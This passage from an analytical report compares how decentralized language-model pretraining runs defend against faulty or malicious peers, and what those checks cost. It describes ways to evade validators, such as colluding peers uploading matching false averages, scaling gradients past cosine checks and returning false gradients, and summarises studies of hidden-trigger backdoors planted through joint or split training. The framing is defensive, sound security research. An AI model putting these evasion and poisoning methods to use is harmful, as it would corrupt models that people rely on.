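For 10 bad peers out of 50, that is 96.3%. The same formula applies if the 10 peers disconnect instead. With duplication, each peer transfers slightly more than four times the size of its layer's weights, compared with slightly more than three times without it.

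Quinque and colleagues argue that the scheme prevents collusion because peers know only their own segments, not who shares them. But one person who controls two peers can compare their lists, find the segment they have in common and upload the same false average from both. With 10 such peers, the person would control 45 segments, or 3.7% of the layer, and the two uploads for each segment would match.

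A more basic limit is that the pairs repeat only the averaging, not the training that came before it. If three peers upload the values 1, 1 and 100 for some weight, both members of the pair responsible for it will correctly report an average of 34. Their results match, so the bad value enters the model. Quinque and colleagues say that a rule more resistant to outliers could replace the average, but the primer's design doesn't include one.

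### Replaying a peer's work

To check the training itself, a validator follows one randomly chosen peer. It copies that peer's weights and optimizer state when the whole layer synchronizes, then processes the same activations and gradients until the next synchronization and compares its results with what the peer uploaded. The peer doesn't know whether a validator is following it. Its reward depends on how many samples it processed successfully.

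Splitting the model makes this kind of check more practical, because a validator needs only enough hardware for one peer's layers and the inputs are already in shared storage. Copying the optimizer state also avoids a problem that the same check would have had in Psyche and Covenant-72B, where a peer's update depends on numbers left over from earlier steps. But participants lose the freedom that Templar gave them, because a peer that found a better way to train would fail the comparison. Quinque and colleagues accept this for now.

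The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It tolerates small rounding differences, but it ignores length. If a peer multiplies its gradients by 1,000 before sending them back, the similarity is still 1. A validator would have to check the length separately, and the primer mentions no such check.

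Coverage depends on how often the peers synchronize, since a validator follows one peer from one synchronization to the next. Each score counts toward a peer's reward for a fixed time and then expires. More frequent synchronization produces more scores and steadier rewards but requires more transfers of complete weights. In simulations by Quinque and colleagues, peers needed to synchronize several times an hour to keep rewards stable when scores expired within ten hours.

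### CLASP: looking for peers with unlucky samples

CLASP, short for Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways, makes use of the random routes. The orchestrator records which peers handled each sample and what the loss was. For each peer *i*, a validator then calculates the average loss over *S*ᵢ, the set of samples that passed through it:

*ℓ̄*ᵢ = (1/|*S*ᵢ|) · Σ *ℓ*ₖ, summed over the samples *k* in *S*ᵢ.

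A peer that ruins its activations should have an unusually high average. The idea comes from Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit among team members.

Quinque and colleagues tried this in a simulation with five layers, five peers per layer and no language model. The program drew each loss at random, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and raised both numbers by 10% if the route included a bad peer. With one bad peer, that peer's expected average loss is 4.95. Honest peers in other layers share a fifth of their samples with it, so their expected average is 4.59. Honest peers in the same layer never share a sample with it, so theirs is 4.50. After a few hundred samples per peer, random variation is far smaller than these gaps, and the bad peers stood out clearly in the simulation.

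The 10% increase was an assumption. Quinque and colleagues expect the real effect to be larger, but a subtle attack could have a much smaller effect. CLASP also cannot directly detect false gradients, because the last stage computes the loss before any gradients travel back. A peer that passes on correct activations and then returns false gradients does not raise the loss of that sample. The damage appears later, in the weights of honest peers in earlier layers, and CLASP might then flag those peers.

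The method also needs accurate losses, but the peers in the last layer compute them. Quinque and colleagues suggest that validators spot-check the losses or recompute them from a compressed version of the model's predictions. They also assume that peers in different layers don't work together.

### What IOTA put into use

Macrocosmos scheduled the launch on Bittensor's main network for June 2, 2025. The release design included the orchestrator, the paired averaging and the replay by validators, but not CLASP, which the company planned to add once the system was stable. The primer's summary nevertheless describes the rewards as if CLASP were already part of them. Quinque and colleagues call all their results preliminary. Their experiments on a real language model tested activation compression, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at most 400 million tokens, and did not test the defenses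 against cheating. The primer contains no results from the live network, so it reports no actual cheating.

If a contributor had trained properly for a day and then uploaded altered weights, Pluralis-8B would have averaged them in, and the company would have had to notice the effect on the loss. IOTA's paired averaging would also have included them, but a validator following that peer would have found that the weights didn't match its own. IOTA therefore has the stronger design, at least for peers that validators check often enough. It also needs more protection, because its participants earn money for each sample they process, while Pluralis' contributors collected points on a leaderboard.

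Participants in both projects still had to trust the organizer. IOTA's orchestrator assigns the layers, pairs and routes, so a dishonest one could put two accomplices in charge of any segment. In Pluralis-8B, the company had machines in all seven stages and kept checkpoints of each stage in its own storage, although it presents its approach as one in which no single party ever holds the complete model. It could therefore test the whole model and return to an earlier version, which no contributor could do.

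## What the runs report about attacks and faults, and what they could not have seen

The table below compares seven runs by the main kinds of defense. "Designed only" means someone had designed the defense for this kind of run, but no account shows it operating. "Absent" means a detailed description of the run leaves the defense out, or the run's developers say they lacked it. "Undocumented" means the public accounts have too little detail to tell.

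| Run | Admission control | Authenticated links | Crash recovery | Update validation | Robust aggregation | Redundancy | On-chain coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | Used | Used | Used | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Training Transformers Together | Used, loosely | Used | Used | Designed only | Designed only | Undocumented | Absent |
| INTELLECT-1 | Used | Used | Used | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
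| Consilience 40B | Used | Used | Used | Designed only | Undocumented | Designed only | Used |
| Templar-1B | Absent | Used | Used | Used | Length scaling only | Used (spare peers) | Used |
| Covenant-72B | Absent | Used | Used | Used | Length scaling only | Used (spare peers) | Used |
| Pluralis-8B | Program check, no approval | Used | Used | Absent | Absent | Used (several copies of each stage) | Absent |

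Templar-1B and Covenant-72B count as having authenticated links because each peer uploaded to its own storage folder, so a file's location identified its sender. Pluralis-8B's extra copies replaced missing peers, but nobody compared the copies' outputs. IOTA has no row because Quinque and colleagues described its design before launch and gave no results from the live network.

Both "Designed only" entries for Consilience refer to the recomputation check that Nous Research proposed for Psyche but had not turned into a working test.

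All seven runs could recover from crashes, but only two, both organized by the same company, tested the content of updates. No account shows any of the seven using a median, a trimmed mean, Krum or centered clipping, although researchers had published all four before sahajBERT's volunteers started.

One likely reason is that a run that can't handle disconnections stops, and the engineers have to fix the problem before they can continue. A run that can't recognize a false update may still finish on schedule with a healthy loss curve. There were also technical obstacles. INTELLECT-1 combined updates through an all-reduce, so nobody saw them separately. Templar's developers did have the separate updates, but they thought the more elaborate rules were too slow. *SENTINEL* (2026) argues that traditional Byzantine-tolerant methods don't work for models split between participants, because false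 data from one stage cascades through the others.

### Each run reported the trouble it could measure

Disconnections are the most common problem in the public accounts, followed closely by slow or failed transfers. These problems did little damage to most of the runs. In the worst case, INTELLECT-1 returned to a checkpoint.

Several accounts also describe peers that were out of sync, but the faults differed. In INTELLECT-1, processes on the same machine could disagree about which peers were still in the run. In Covenant-72B, some peers fell behind the validator's copy of the model. In Pluralis-8B, copies of the same stage diverged when averaging failed. Any of these faults can harm training even when every peer is honest. They also make a dishonest peer somewhat harder to identify, since a harmful update from an outdated model looks like an accident.

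Only the Covenant-72B paper (Lidin et al.) mentions suspected copying, though copying may also have happened in other runs. Templar-1B and Covenant-72B were the only two of the seven runs that paid peers in tokens, so their peers had the most to gain from copying. They were also the only two with a test that could expose it.

The same pattern holds for the other runs. INTELLECT-1 checked every peer's heartbeat and measured the bandwidth between every pair, and its report covers network problems at length. Pluralis counted how many peers completed each averaging round, so it could describe the failures in detail. None of the runs' reports describes testing the model for hidden behavior or finding any.

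Bad updates also remain a possible cause of the jumps in Consilience's loss and the late plateau in Covenant-72B's loss, because nobody has published an analysis of individual peers' updates.

### No run documents a deliberate poisoning attempt

No public account of these runs describes anyone trying to poison the model, either to ruin it or to plant a backdoor. The closest is the story in Learn Bittensor's guide of the participant who found that very large values could disrupt Templar's subnet. The guide doesn't say whether that person wanted to damage the model, earn more or expose a flaw.

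The Templar-1B paper's remark about "byzantine peers" implies that some peers did send bad updates. But Lidin and colleagues use the term for faulty peers as well as malicious ones, and add that a peer may accidentally send a bad update while trying in good faith to increase its rewards.

The lack of reports may reflect a lack of attacks. Contributors to INTELLECT-1 paid for their own GPU time, and the companies that supplied machines for Psyche's first test had reputations to protect. The models were also poor targets. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that INTELLECT-1 lagged behind the best models of its time, which had trained on ten times as much text. A backdoor in it would probably have reached few people.

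Payments mostly encourage free-riding, which makes it a likelier problem than sabotage in a paid run. A free-rider needs the run to continue and the tokens to keep their value. A saboteur who visibly ruins the model destroys the source of the rewards, so they have little financial motive unless they can profit from a fall in the token's price. Covenant-72B's organizers reported suspected copying, which is a form of free-riding. Unpaid runs may also start paying participants, since Prime Intellect's release post for INTELLECT-1 listed new economic incentives among its next steps.

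However, a real attack might never have become public. The operators may not have noticed it, because most of the runs did not test the updates and a backdoor can pass Gauntlet's loss test.

Operators who noticed an attack would have had reasons to keep quiet. They also use their announcements to recruit contributors, and news of an attack could put those people off or lower the price of a token. Publishing the details before fixing the weakness would also help the next attacker. There is no evidence that anyone concealed an attack, but the formal reports leave out known problems, such as Templar's Christmas disruption and the memory failures of Covenant-72B's validator, so they might also leave out an embarrassing attack.

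Outsiders would find it hard to investigate sabotage after a run. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's training data and intermediate checkpoints, but each checkpoint contains only the peers' combined work. Covenant-72B's peers uploaded separate files, which would be much better evidence, but each peer controlled the folder that held its own files, so a saboteur could presumably have deleted them.

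### How much "none seen" should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate what the silence is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at any reports, that someone attacked a particular run. Let *d* be the probability that the operators would notice such an attack and publish it. If nobody reports attacks that didn't happen, the probability of an attack after hearing nothing is

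P(attack | no report) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that someone subtly attacked a run. The operators have a 10% chance of noticing such an attack and, if they notice it, a 50% chance of publishing it. Then *d* is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the suspicion falls from 10% to about 9.5%. The table shows the effect of other values of *d* on the same starting suspicion.

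| Chance that operators notice and publish | Suspicion after no report |
|---|---|
| 95% (a crude attack that wrecks the loss curve) | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 5% (a subtle attack) | 9.5% |
| 0% (operators have no means of noticing) | 10% |

All these numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When a run reports no attacks, that is good evidence that no obvious attack happened, but it is almost no evidence against attacks the operators couldn't detect.

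Even several silent runs together are weak evidence against subtle attacks. At *d* = 0.05, each silent run multiplies the odds that someone subtly attacks every run, rather than that nobody attacks any, by 0.95. It would take 14 silent runs, twice the number compared above, to cut those odds in half.

Subtle attacks on these runs may well have been unlikely, but the reason to believe so is that participants had little motive to attack. That reason would not apply to a model that millions of people or a government relied on.

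### Experiments with one hostile participant

Outside researchers have tested comparable checks against participants who were trying to get past them. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied joint training that starts from a safety-trained model, using three widely used language models. The server rejected updates that made the model worse at ordinary tasks. It also put malicious questions to each participant's uploaded model and looked for harmful answers.

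Both defenses worked against a simple attack. But a single participant using a more careful attack could make the shared model give harmful answers when a hidden trigger was present. The attack succeeded 80% of the time without reducing ordinary performance, and the detection rate was only 7%. (This isn't the same as *d* in the calculation above. Repeated checks over a long run might catch more, and *d* also depends on whether the operators publish what they find.)

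The check on ordinary tasks closely resembles Gauntlet's loss test, since both measure whether an update helps with normal material. No report on a pretraining run describes anything like the malicious questions. In a summary of their work, Tang and colleagues name INTELLECT-1's style of training as one of their intended settings.

Their percentages don't carry over to pretraining, though. A model that is still learning to predict text has no safety training to undermine. Testing it with malicious questions would do little to help a server detect an attack, because an honestly trained base model may also give harmful answers. Pretraining also involves far more training by honest participants, which might overwrite a hidden behavior, although a patient attacker would get more chances to reinforce it.

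A pretrained model also usually goes through further training before people use it. After the public run, INTELLECT-1's developers carried out 16 fine-tuning runs and 8 rounds of preference training, then merged candidate models 16 times. The effects of an attack during pretraining would have had to persist through all of these steps.

Later training isn't a reliable fix, however. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied a model split between participants, as in Pluralis' runs. They divided a 1-billion-parameter chat model into four equal stages and gave the attacker one of the middle stages while the other participants fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. Afterward, the model gave unsafe replies to 94% of dangerous requests that contained the attacker's hidden trigger, compared with 20% after the same fine-tuning without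 an attack. The loss on held-out text hardly changed. Additional safety training reduced the attack's success rate, but it remained above 60%.

This attack also targeted a finished model, and the attacker needed a copy of it beforehand. No such copy exists when pretraining starts from random weights. Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model and one division into stages, so their figures show what is possible but may not be typical. They also point out that attacks meant only to ruin a split model are easier to detect, because performance drops.

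Some results on defenses are also encouraging. *SENTINEL* proposes checks on the data that passes between stages and tests them in more than 75 attack setups, some with hundreds of workers. It reports F1 scores above 90%. An F1 score combines the share of bad workers that a detector flags with the share of flagged workers that are bad. If 10 of 100 workers are bad, a detector that flags nine of them and one honest worker has an F1 score of 90%.

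The worker it missed could still do harm. If the 100 workers formed five stages of 20 and shared the work equally, that worker would handle 5% of the training samples. The tests covered only the attacks the researchers tried, and a new attack might do better. No public account shows any of the runs above using these checks.

### Approving participants or checking their work

The strongest argument for whitelisting is that no purely technical check can reliably count people. In lecture slides on network attacks, Christian Grothoff cites Douceur's conclusion that a network cannot realistically stop Sybil attacks completely without a trusted authority to certify identities. Sybil attacks matter here because most robust aggregation rules need an honest majority.

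Grothoff lists two partial substitutes for a trusted authority: relying on an outside identifier and making identities expensive. The open runs used versions of both. Pluralis-8B required Hugging Face accounts, and Covenant-72B had a hardware requirement.

An attacker with many false identities can also use them to surround an honest peer and cut it off from the rest of the network, which is called an eclipse attack. A newcomer that downloads the model from other peers, as Psyche allows, could then receive an altered copy from the attacker's peers.

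Approval also makes participants accountable in principle. A hosting company that sabotaged a run could lose customers or face a lawsuit, while an anonymous peer can register again. But accountability requires the organizer to know who each participant is, which participant sent each update and whether the update was bad. No run's organizers knew all three. INTELLECT-1's organizers controlled admission, but the all-reduce hid individual updates. Covenant-72B's organizers could trace every update to a registration but not to a person. Consilience's organizers chose the participants and could trace their results, but had no working test of whether a result was correct.

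Approval also doesn't protect a run if someone breaks into an approved company's machine, because the machine's updates still arrive with valid credentials. Whitelisted runs therefore still need to check the content of updates, although their organizers have had less reason to build such checks.

Whitelisting also gives a lot of power to whoever keeps the list. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that concentrating AI development in a few organizations creates points of control and raises the risk of misuse. They were writing about large AI companies, but a training run that people can join only through one company's platform also has a point of control. For example, Pluralis says that if a government caused cloud providers to cancel their GPU contracts at short notice, a run that also accepted privately owned machines could continue more slowly.

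Templar-1B and Covenant-72B did not restrict entry to a list of approved participants, but they still required trust in a leading validator, which decided whose updates entered the model. Using several independent validators would spread this trust only if each one repeated the tests and none could overrule the others.

After INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect took a middle course. In INTELLECT-2, outsiders only generated text, and the company's machines computed every model update. Jaghouar and colleagues split the system into separate programs that exchange only data and checkpoints, so a contributor's machine never has to run the training program. This works for reinforcement learning, where generating text is a large part of the work. In pretraining, computing the updates is nearly all of the work, so an organizer who kept that part would leave little for outsiders to do.

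For a model that people will depend on, approved participants and traceable updates are the safer choice for now, because no available check reliably detects hidden behavior. Open runs are better for testing the checks, since they attract people with a reason to cheat. Covenant-72B's organizers could have helped a great deal with this by publishing how many updates they rejected for each reason and how many of those rejections were mistakes.

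## What the protections cost in training speed

Covenant-72B's validator could reject a single update because each one arrived as a separate file. INTELLECT-1's organizers had no separate files to check because the peers added their updates together while sending them. A run's communication method therefore determines which checks are possible, and much of the slowdown from checking comes from moving data.

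### Sums and separate updates

In a ring all-reduce with *n* peers, each peer cuts its update into *n* slices. Each slice travels around the ring, and every peer adds its own numbers before passing it on. After *n* − 1 hops the sums are complete, and *n* − 1 more hops deliver them to everyone. The only raw data a peer receives is one slice from its neighbor, so no peer can measure the length of another's whole update or its effect on the loss.

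If an update has size *S* and each link has speed *B*, the times are

*T*(all-reduce) = 2(*n* − 1)*S* / (*nB*)

*T*(all-gather) = (*n* − 1)*S* / *B*.

An all-reduce moves at most 2*S* over each link, regardless of the number of peers. An all-gather moves more data over each link with every added peer, and with *n* peers it takes *n*/2 times as long as the all-reduce.

INTELLECT-1's updates were about 10 gigabytes each in 8-bit form. The table assumes 14 peers, links of 1 gigabit per second and 38 minutes of training per round.

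| Method | Data each peer receives | Time | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce, 8-bit numbers | 18.6 GB | 149 seconds | 94% |
| All-gather, 8-bit numbers | 130 GB | 1,040 seconds | 69% |
| All-gather, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 3.6 GB | 28 seconds | 99% |

With 8-bit numbers, sending every peer the separate updates would have slowed training by about a quarter. The slowdown would have been greater on the real network, where the median all-reduce across three continents took 469 seconds, according to Jaghouar and colleagues. Sending the separate updates would have taken seven times as long, or 55 minutes, which is longer than the training between all-reduces.

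The protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues is a compromise. Each peer receives everyone's version of one slice directly and can combine those versions with a median or a clipped mean. The amount of traffic is the same as in a ring, but someone would still have to collect all of an update's slices to test its effect on the loss. The direct exchange also uses the link between every pair of peers, including the slow links that INTELLECT-1's software arranged its ring to avoid.

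### Compression makes inspection affordable

The last row of the table shows why separate updates were practical for Covenant-72B. An uncompressed update for a model of that size would be 291 gigabytes. Compressing it 146-fold leaves about 2 gigabytes, small enough for peers to put in online storage and for a validator to download and score the updates one at a time. Keeping every submitted update from the run for later investigation would have taken about 300 terabytes.

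An all-gather, which sends every compressed update to every peer, is even faster than an 8-bit all-reduce when the group is small. Covenant-72B's files are about 37 times smaller than 8-bit ones, so the all-gather is faster until *n*/2 exceeds 37, at about 73 peers. A much larger run would have to compress further or give up some of the inspection.

The compression takes almost no time. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, measured 0.03% extra computation per round. However, compression can reduce model quality when peers communicate less often. In the paper's experiments, 16 workers trained 512-million-parameter models, keeping 64 of every 4,096 numbers, as Covenant-72B did. With 15 local steps per round, the final loss was 2.76, about the same as the 2.77 for DiLoCo without this sparsification. With 100 local steps,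 it was 3.06, clearly worse than DiLoCo's 2.94.

INTELLECT-1 used 100 local steps, so its organizers could not simply have adopted this compression and kept 99% utilization. If its peers had exchanged updates every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B, each round would have had 11.4 minutes of training and 28 seconds of communication, for 96% utilization. That would still have been slightly better than the all-reduce under the same assumptions.

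### The 70-second figure

Lidin and colleagues report that each round of Covenant-72B had 20 minutes of training followed by an average of 70 seconds of communication, a utilization of 94.5%. They also assume that no machine uploaded faster than 110 megabits per second or downloaded faster than 500, which is inconsistent with the 70-second average.

An update of 2 gigabytes is about 15,900 megabits, so uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes 145 seconds, twice the reported total. Downloading 19 other updates at 500 megabits per second takes another 605 seconds. If peers upload and then download, communication takes 12.5 minutes per round and utilization is about 62%.

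Packing the data better would not close the gap. Most of each file consists of the positions of the selected numbers, stored at 12 bits each. At the theoretical minimum of 7.36 bits, the upload would still take 97 seconds. The total also includes the upload, since Lidin and colleagues define the communication phase as everything other than the local training steps.

The 70-second figure appears to come from a test before the run. An early version of the paper by Sarfi and colleagues reports the same time and the same two speeds for a trial with a 70-billion-parameter model, but describes live training only up to 8 billion parameters. It reports that the "test node" never exceeded those speeds. The same passage gives 12 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, although the upload alone would take about 16 seconds at the stated limit with the compression used in Covenant-72B.

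Neither paper states an assumption that reconciles the figures. If the speeds were really in megabytes per second, the upload would take 18 seconds and the downloads 76, which is much closer to the 70 seconds, but that unit is a guess. The 70 seconds may still be about right for the peers that took part, because machines with eight B200s usually sit in data centers with fast connections. To finish in that time, they would have needed about 4.5 gigabits per second.

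At 21 minutes and 10 seconds per round, the run's 6,190 rounds would have taken 91 days and ended around December 12, 2025, but Epoch AI described the run as still under way on December 29. If that description was up to date, rounds took at least 25 minutes on average, counting any interruptions. The validator's memory failures could explain some of the difference.

The 94.5% figure also includes the whole 20-minute window as training time. The window had a fixed length, so a peer that finished early and waited would still count as fully used.

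### Waiting for newcomers

INTELLECT-1 stopped all its peers for 30 to 60 minutes whenever it admitted a new one, so that every copy of the model started from the same point. If this happened every three days, a 45-minute pause would take up 45 of every 4,320 minutes, or about 1% of the run, which is a small loss for that protection.

The training time lost depends on how often peers arrive. Pluralis-8B had 669 arrivals in 40 days. Pausing the run for 30 minutes at each arrival would have taken 14 days in total, or about 35% of the run. Pluralis instead made each newcomer wait while the others kept training, so the rest of the network lost almost no time. For 400 steps, or more than five hours, a new machine received averages but processed no text. If about 60 outside machines were present at a time and every arrival went through the full wait, the waits took up about 7% of those machines'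 time.

The two methods are closer in machine time than they look. Pausing 13 working peers for 45 minutes uses almost 10 peer-hours, while Pluralis' wait used five to six hours of one much smaller machine. INTELLECT-1's original method, which let the other peers keep training during the download, would have used less machine time than either.

Some of the lost speed is unrelated to protection. Pluralis-8B barely checked what contributors sent, yet Avraham and colleagues report that it processed only 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a centralized H100 system. Much of that loss came from slow links, mismatched GPUs and contributors constantly leaving, which would also slow a run with thorough checks.

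### What the spare peers cost

Covenant-72B had an average of 24.4 active peers and used updates from 16.9 of them, so about 31% of the submitted updates never reached the model. Multiplying the two losses gives

0.945 × 16.9 / 24.4 ≈ 0.65.

By this estimate, about 65% of the active peers' time went into work that became part of the model. With the slower communication calculated above, that share would be about 43%.

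The 65% figure leaves out the validators. Lidin and colleagues don't say how many there were or what hardware they used. If each validator had the same eight-GPU setup as a peer, counting one would lower the figure to about 63%, and counting two would lower it to about 60%.

The peers worked at the same time, so removing the unused ones would not have made a round shorter, and the 35% does not measure how much security slowed the run. The unused peers consumed hardware, electricity and rewards, but only the empty places among the 20 reduced how much text a round covered. Some of the unused updates were also late or faulty, and would have been worthless even without any checks.

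Using the spare peers' good updates would have helped less than their number suggests, because adding workers to this kind of training has diminishing returns. When Sarfi and colleagues doubled the number of workers from 16 to 32 on the same amount of text, the loss rose from 2.76 to 2.79.

The spare peers also made the run more resilient. Suppose each peer has a 90% chance of delivering a usable update, independently of the others. An average of 18 places are filled with exactly 20 peers, and 19.9 with 24. The group uses 20% more machines to get about 10% more useful work per round and protection against a sudden departure. Part of Covenant-72B's 31% came from running these spare peers.

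### Repeating the work

Recomputation is expensive because every repeated step uses a GPU that could have trained on new text. If checkers repeat a fraction *q* of all the work, the share of total capacity that goes into checking is

*q* / (1 + *q*).

| Work repeated | Share of capacity spent on checking |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All of it once | 50% |
| All of it twice | 67% |

The last row corresponds to three copies of everything, the minimum for outvoting one bad peer.

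Checking 1% of the work takes little extra computation, but it can take thousands of steps to catch someone who cheats only occasionally, as the calculation for Psyche showed. *SENTINEL*, the Pluralis study of models split between participants, adds that some attacks do their damage within a few steps, before a random check is likely to find them.

The formula also leaves out the data a checker needs. To repeat a Covenant-72B peer's round, a checker would need the peer's optimizer state, which holds two numbers per parameter, and the leftovers from earlier compression, which add a third number per parameter. At four bytes per number, that comes to 873 gigabytes. Sending it at 110 megabits per second would take almost 18 hours, to check 20 minutes of training. A faster connection would shorten the transfer. A checker could also avoid most of it by following one peer for many rounds, as IOTA's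 validators were meant to, but it would then spend all its time on that peer.

Gauntlet's loss test takes much less computation than repeating a peer's training. A validator computes the loss on two samples, before and after applying the peer's update, which takes four forward passes. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as calculating the loss. If each sample has *s* tokens and the peer trained on *T*, the test takes about 4*s* / 3*T* as much computation as repeating the training. A Covenant-72B peer processed 11.8 million tokens per round at the standard settings. With samples of 100,000 tokens (an invented figure, since Lidin and colleagues say only that the samples were small), a test would take about 1% as much computation as repeating the round.

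*SENTINEL* proposes a way to avoid recomputation when peers hold only part of a model. Trusted verifiers between the stages keep a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through. They compare each new result with the average in four ways, including how many signs have flipped. They record a violation if a result deviates too far, and ban the peer after five violations. They ban a peer immediately for an extreme deviation, and remove one violation after 100 clean steps in a row.

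The comparisons need so little computation that they can run on ordinary processors without a GPU, whereas duplicating all the work would take half the network's resources. But the method needs a starting period with only honest peers, and all the data has to go through the verifiers. Pluralis-8B's trainers could have done the checks. In the company's newer design, peers send data directly to each other, and adding verifiers would bring back the extra step that direct transfers removed.

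### What robust aggregation would have cost

Few published measurements show how much robust aggregation slows language-model pretraining. The most detailed are still from Gorbunov and colleagues in 2021, who used a model with only about 17 million parameters. Clipping took less than 4% of a training step on a CPU and under a tenth of a second on a GPU. No one appears to have published the overhead of a median, Krum or centered clipping in an internet run with billions of parameters.

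A rough extrapolation suggests that computing time wasn't the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 had almost 600 times as many parameters as the model in those tests and a similar number of peers. If clipping time grows in proportion to the parameter count, clipping would have taken less than a minute on a GPU, once every 38 minutes. On a CPU, where INTELLECT-1 ran its outer optimizer step, it could have taken eight minutes or more, so the delay would have depended on the implementation.

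The larger slowdown may come from the model learning less in each round. Krum keeps one update and discards the rest, so in a group of 14 honest peers it discards the work of 13. A median wastes less. If the honest peers' numbers are normally distributed, the median of many of them is about as precise as the mean of 64% of them, so a group using the median would need roughly 50% more peers to match the precision of the mean.

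Covenant-72B's compression makes it practical to send each peer's update separately, but it creates a further problem for the median, one of the simplest ways to combine those updates safely. Each peer sends only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, and the others count as zero. The median is therefore zero for any parameter that fewer than half the peers selected. Unless the peers mostly chose the same positions, taking the median would erase most of the update.

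Scaling each update by its length avoids this because it doesn't compare the updates number by number. It takes one pass through each file, and it did not slow learning in the Templar-1B simulations by Lidin and colleagues. It is the only form of robust aggregation in these runs that had almost no effect on either computing time or learning speed.

### Cheap and expensive checks

The estimates below combine reported figures with the calculations above. Because the runs differ in size, the estimates show orders of magnitude, not an exact ranking.

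| Protection | Approximate cost | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, timing and format checks | A few small messages per round | INTELLECT-1 (heartbeats), Templar-1B, Covenant-72B |
| Proofs of receipt | About 1,000 bits per witness for 100 results | Consilience 40B |
| Scaling updates by length | One pass over each update | Templar-1B, Covenant-72B |
| Pausing for newcomers | About 1% of training time | INTELLECT-1 |
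| Loss test on a few peers | Perhaps 1% of the cost of repeating their work, plus a validator's machine | Templar-1B, Covenant-72B |
| Repeating 10% of the work | 9% of capacity | None |
| Spare peers | Part of the 31% of updates left unused | Covenant-72B |
| Repeating all the work | 50% of capacity | None |

The runs mostly followed this order, using the cheap checks and avoiding recomputation. But cheap checks are cheap because they look at so little.

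In the Pluralis-8B run, the company's own machines received each contributor's weights separately before averaging them. Pluralis could therefore have limited how far any one contributor moved the average, with no extra communication and very little computation. Avraham and colleagues describe no such limit.

Covenant-72B's protections were among those that took the most compute. Repeating a tenth of its peers' work to check it would have taken less compute than the run put into work it left unused. But rechecks could not have replaced the spare peers, which also filled in for peers that disconnected.
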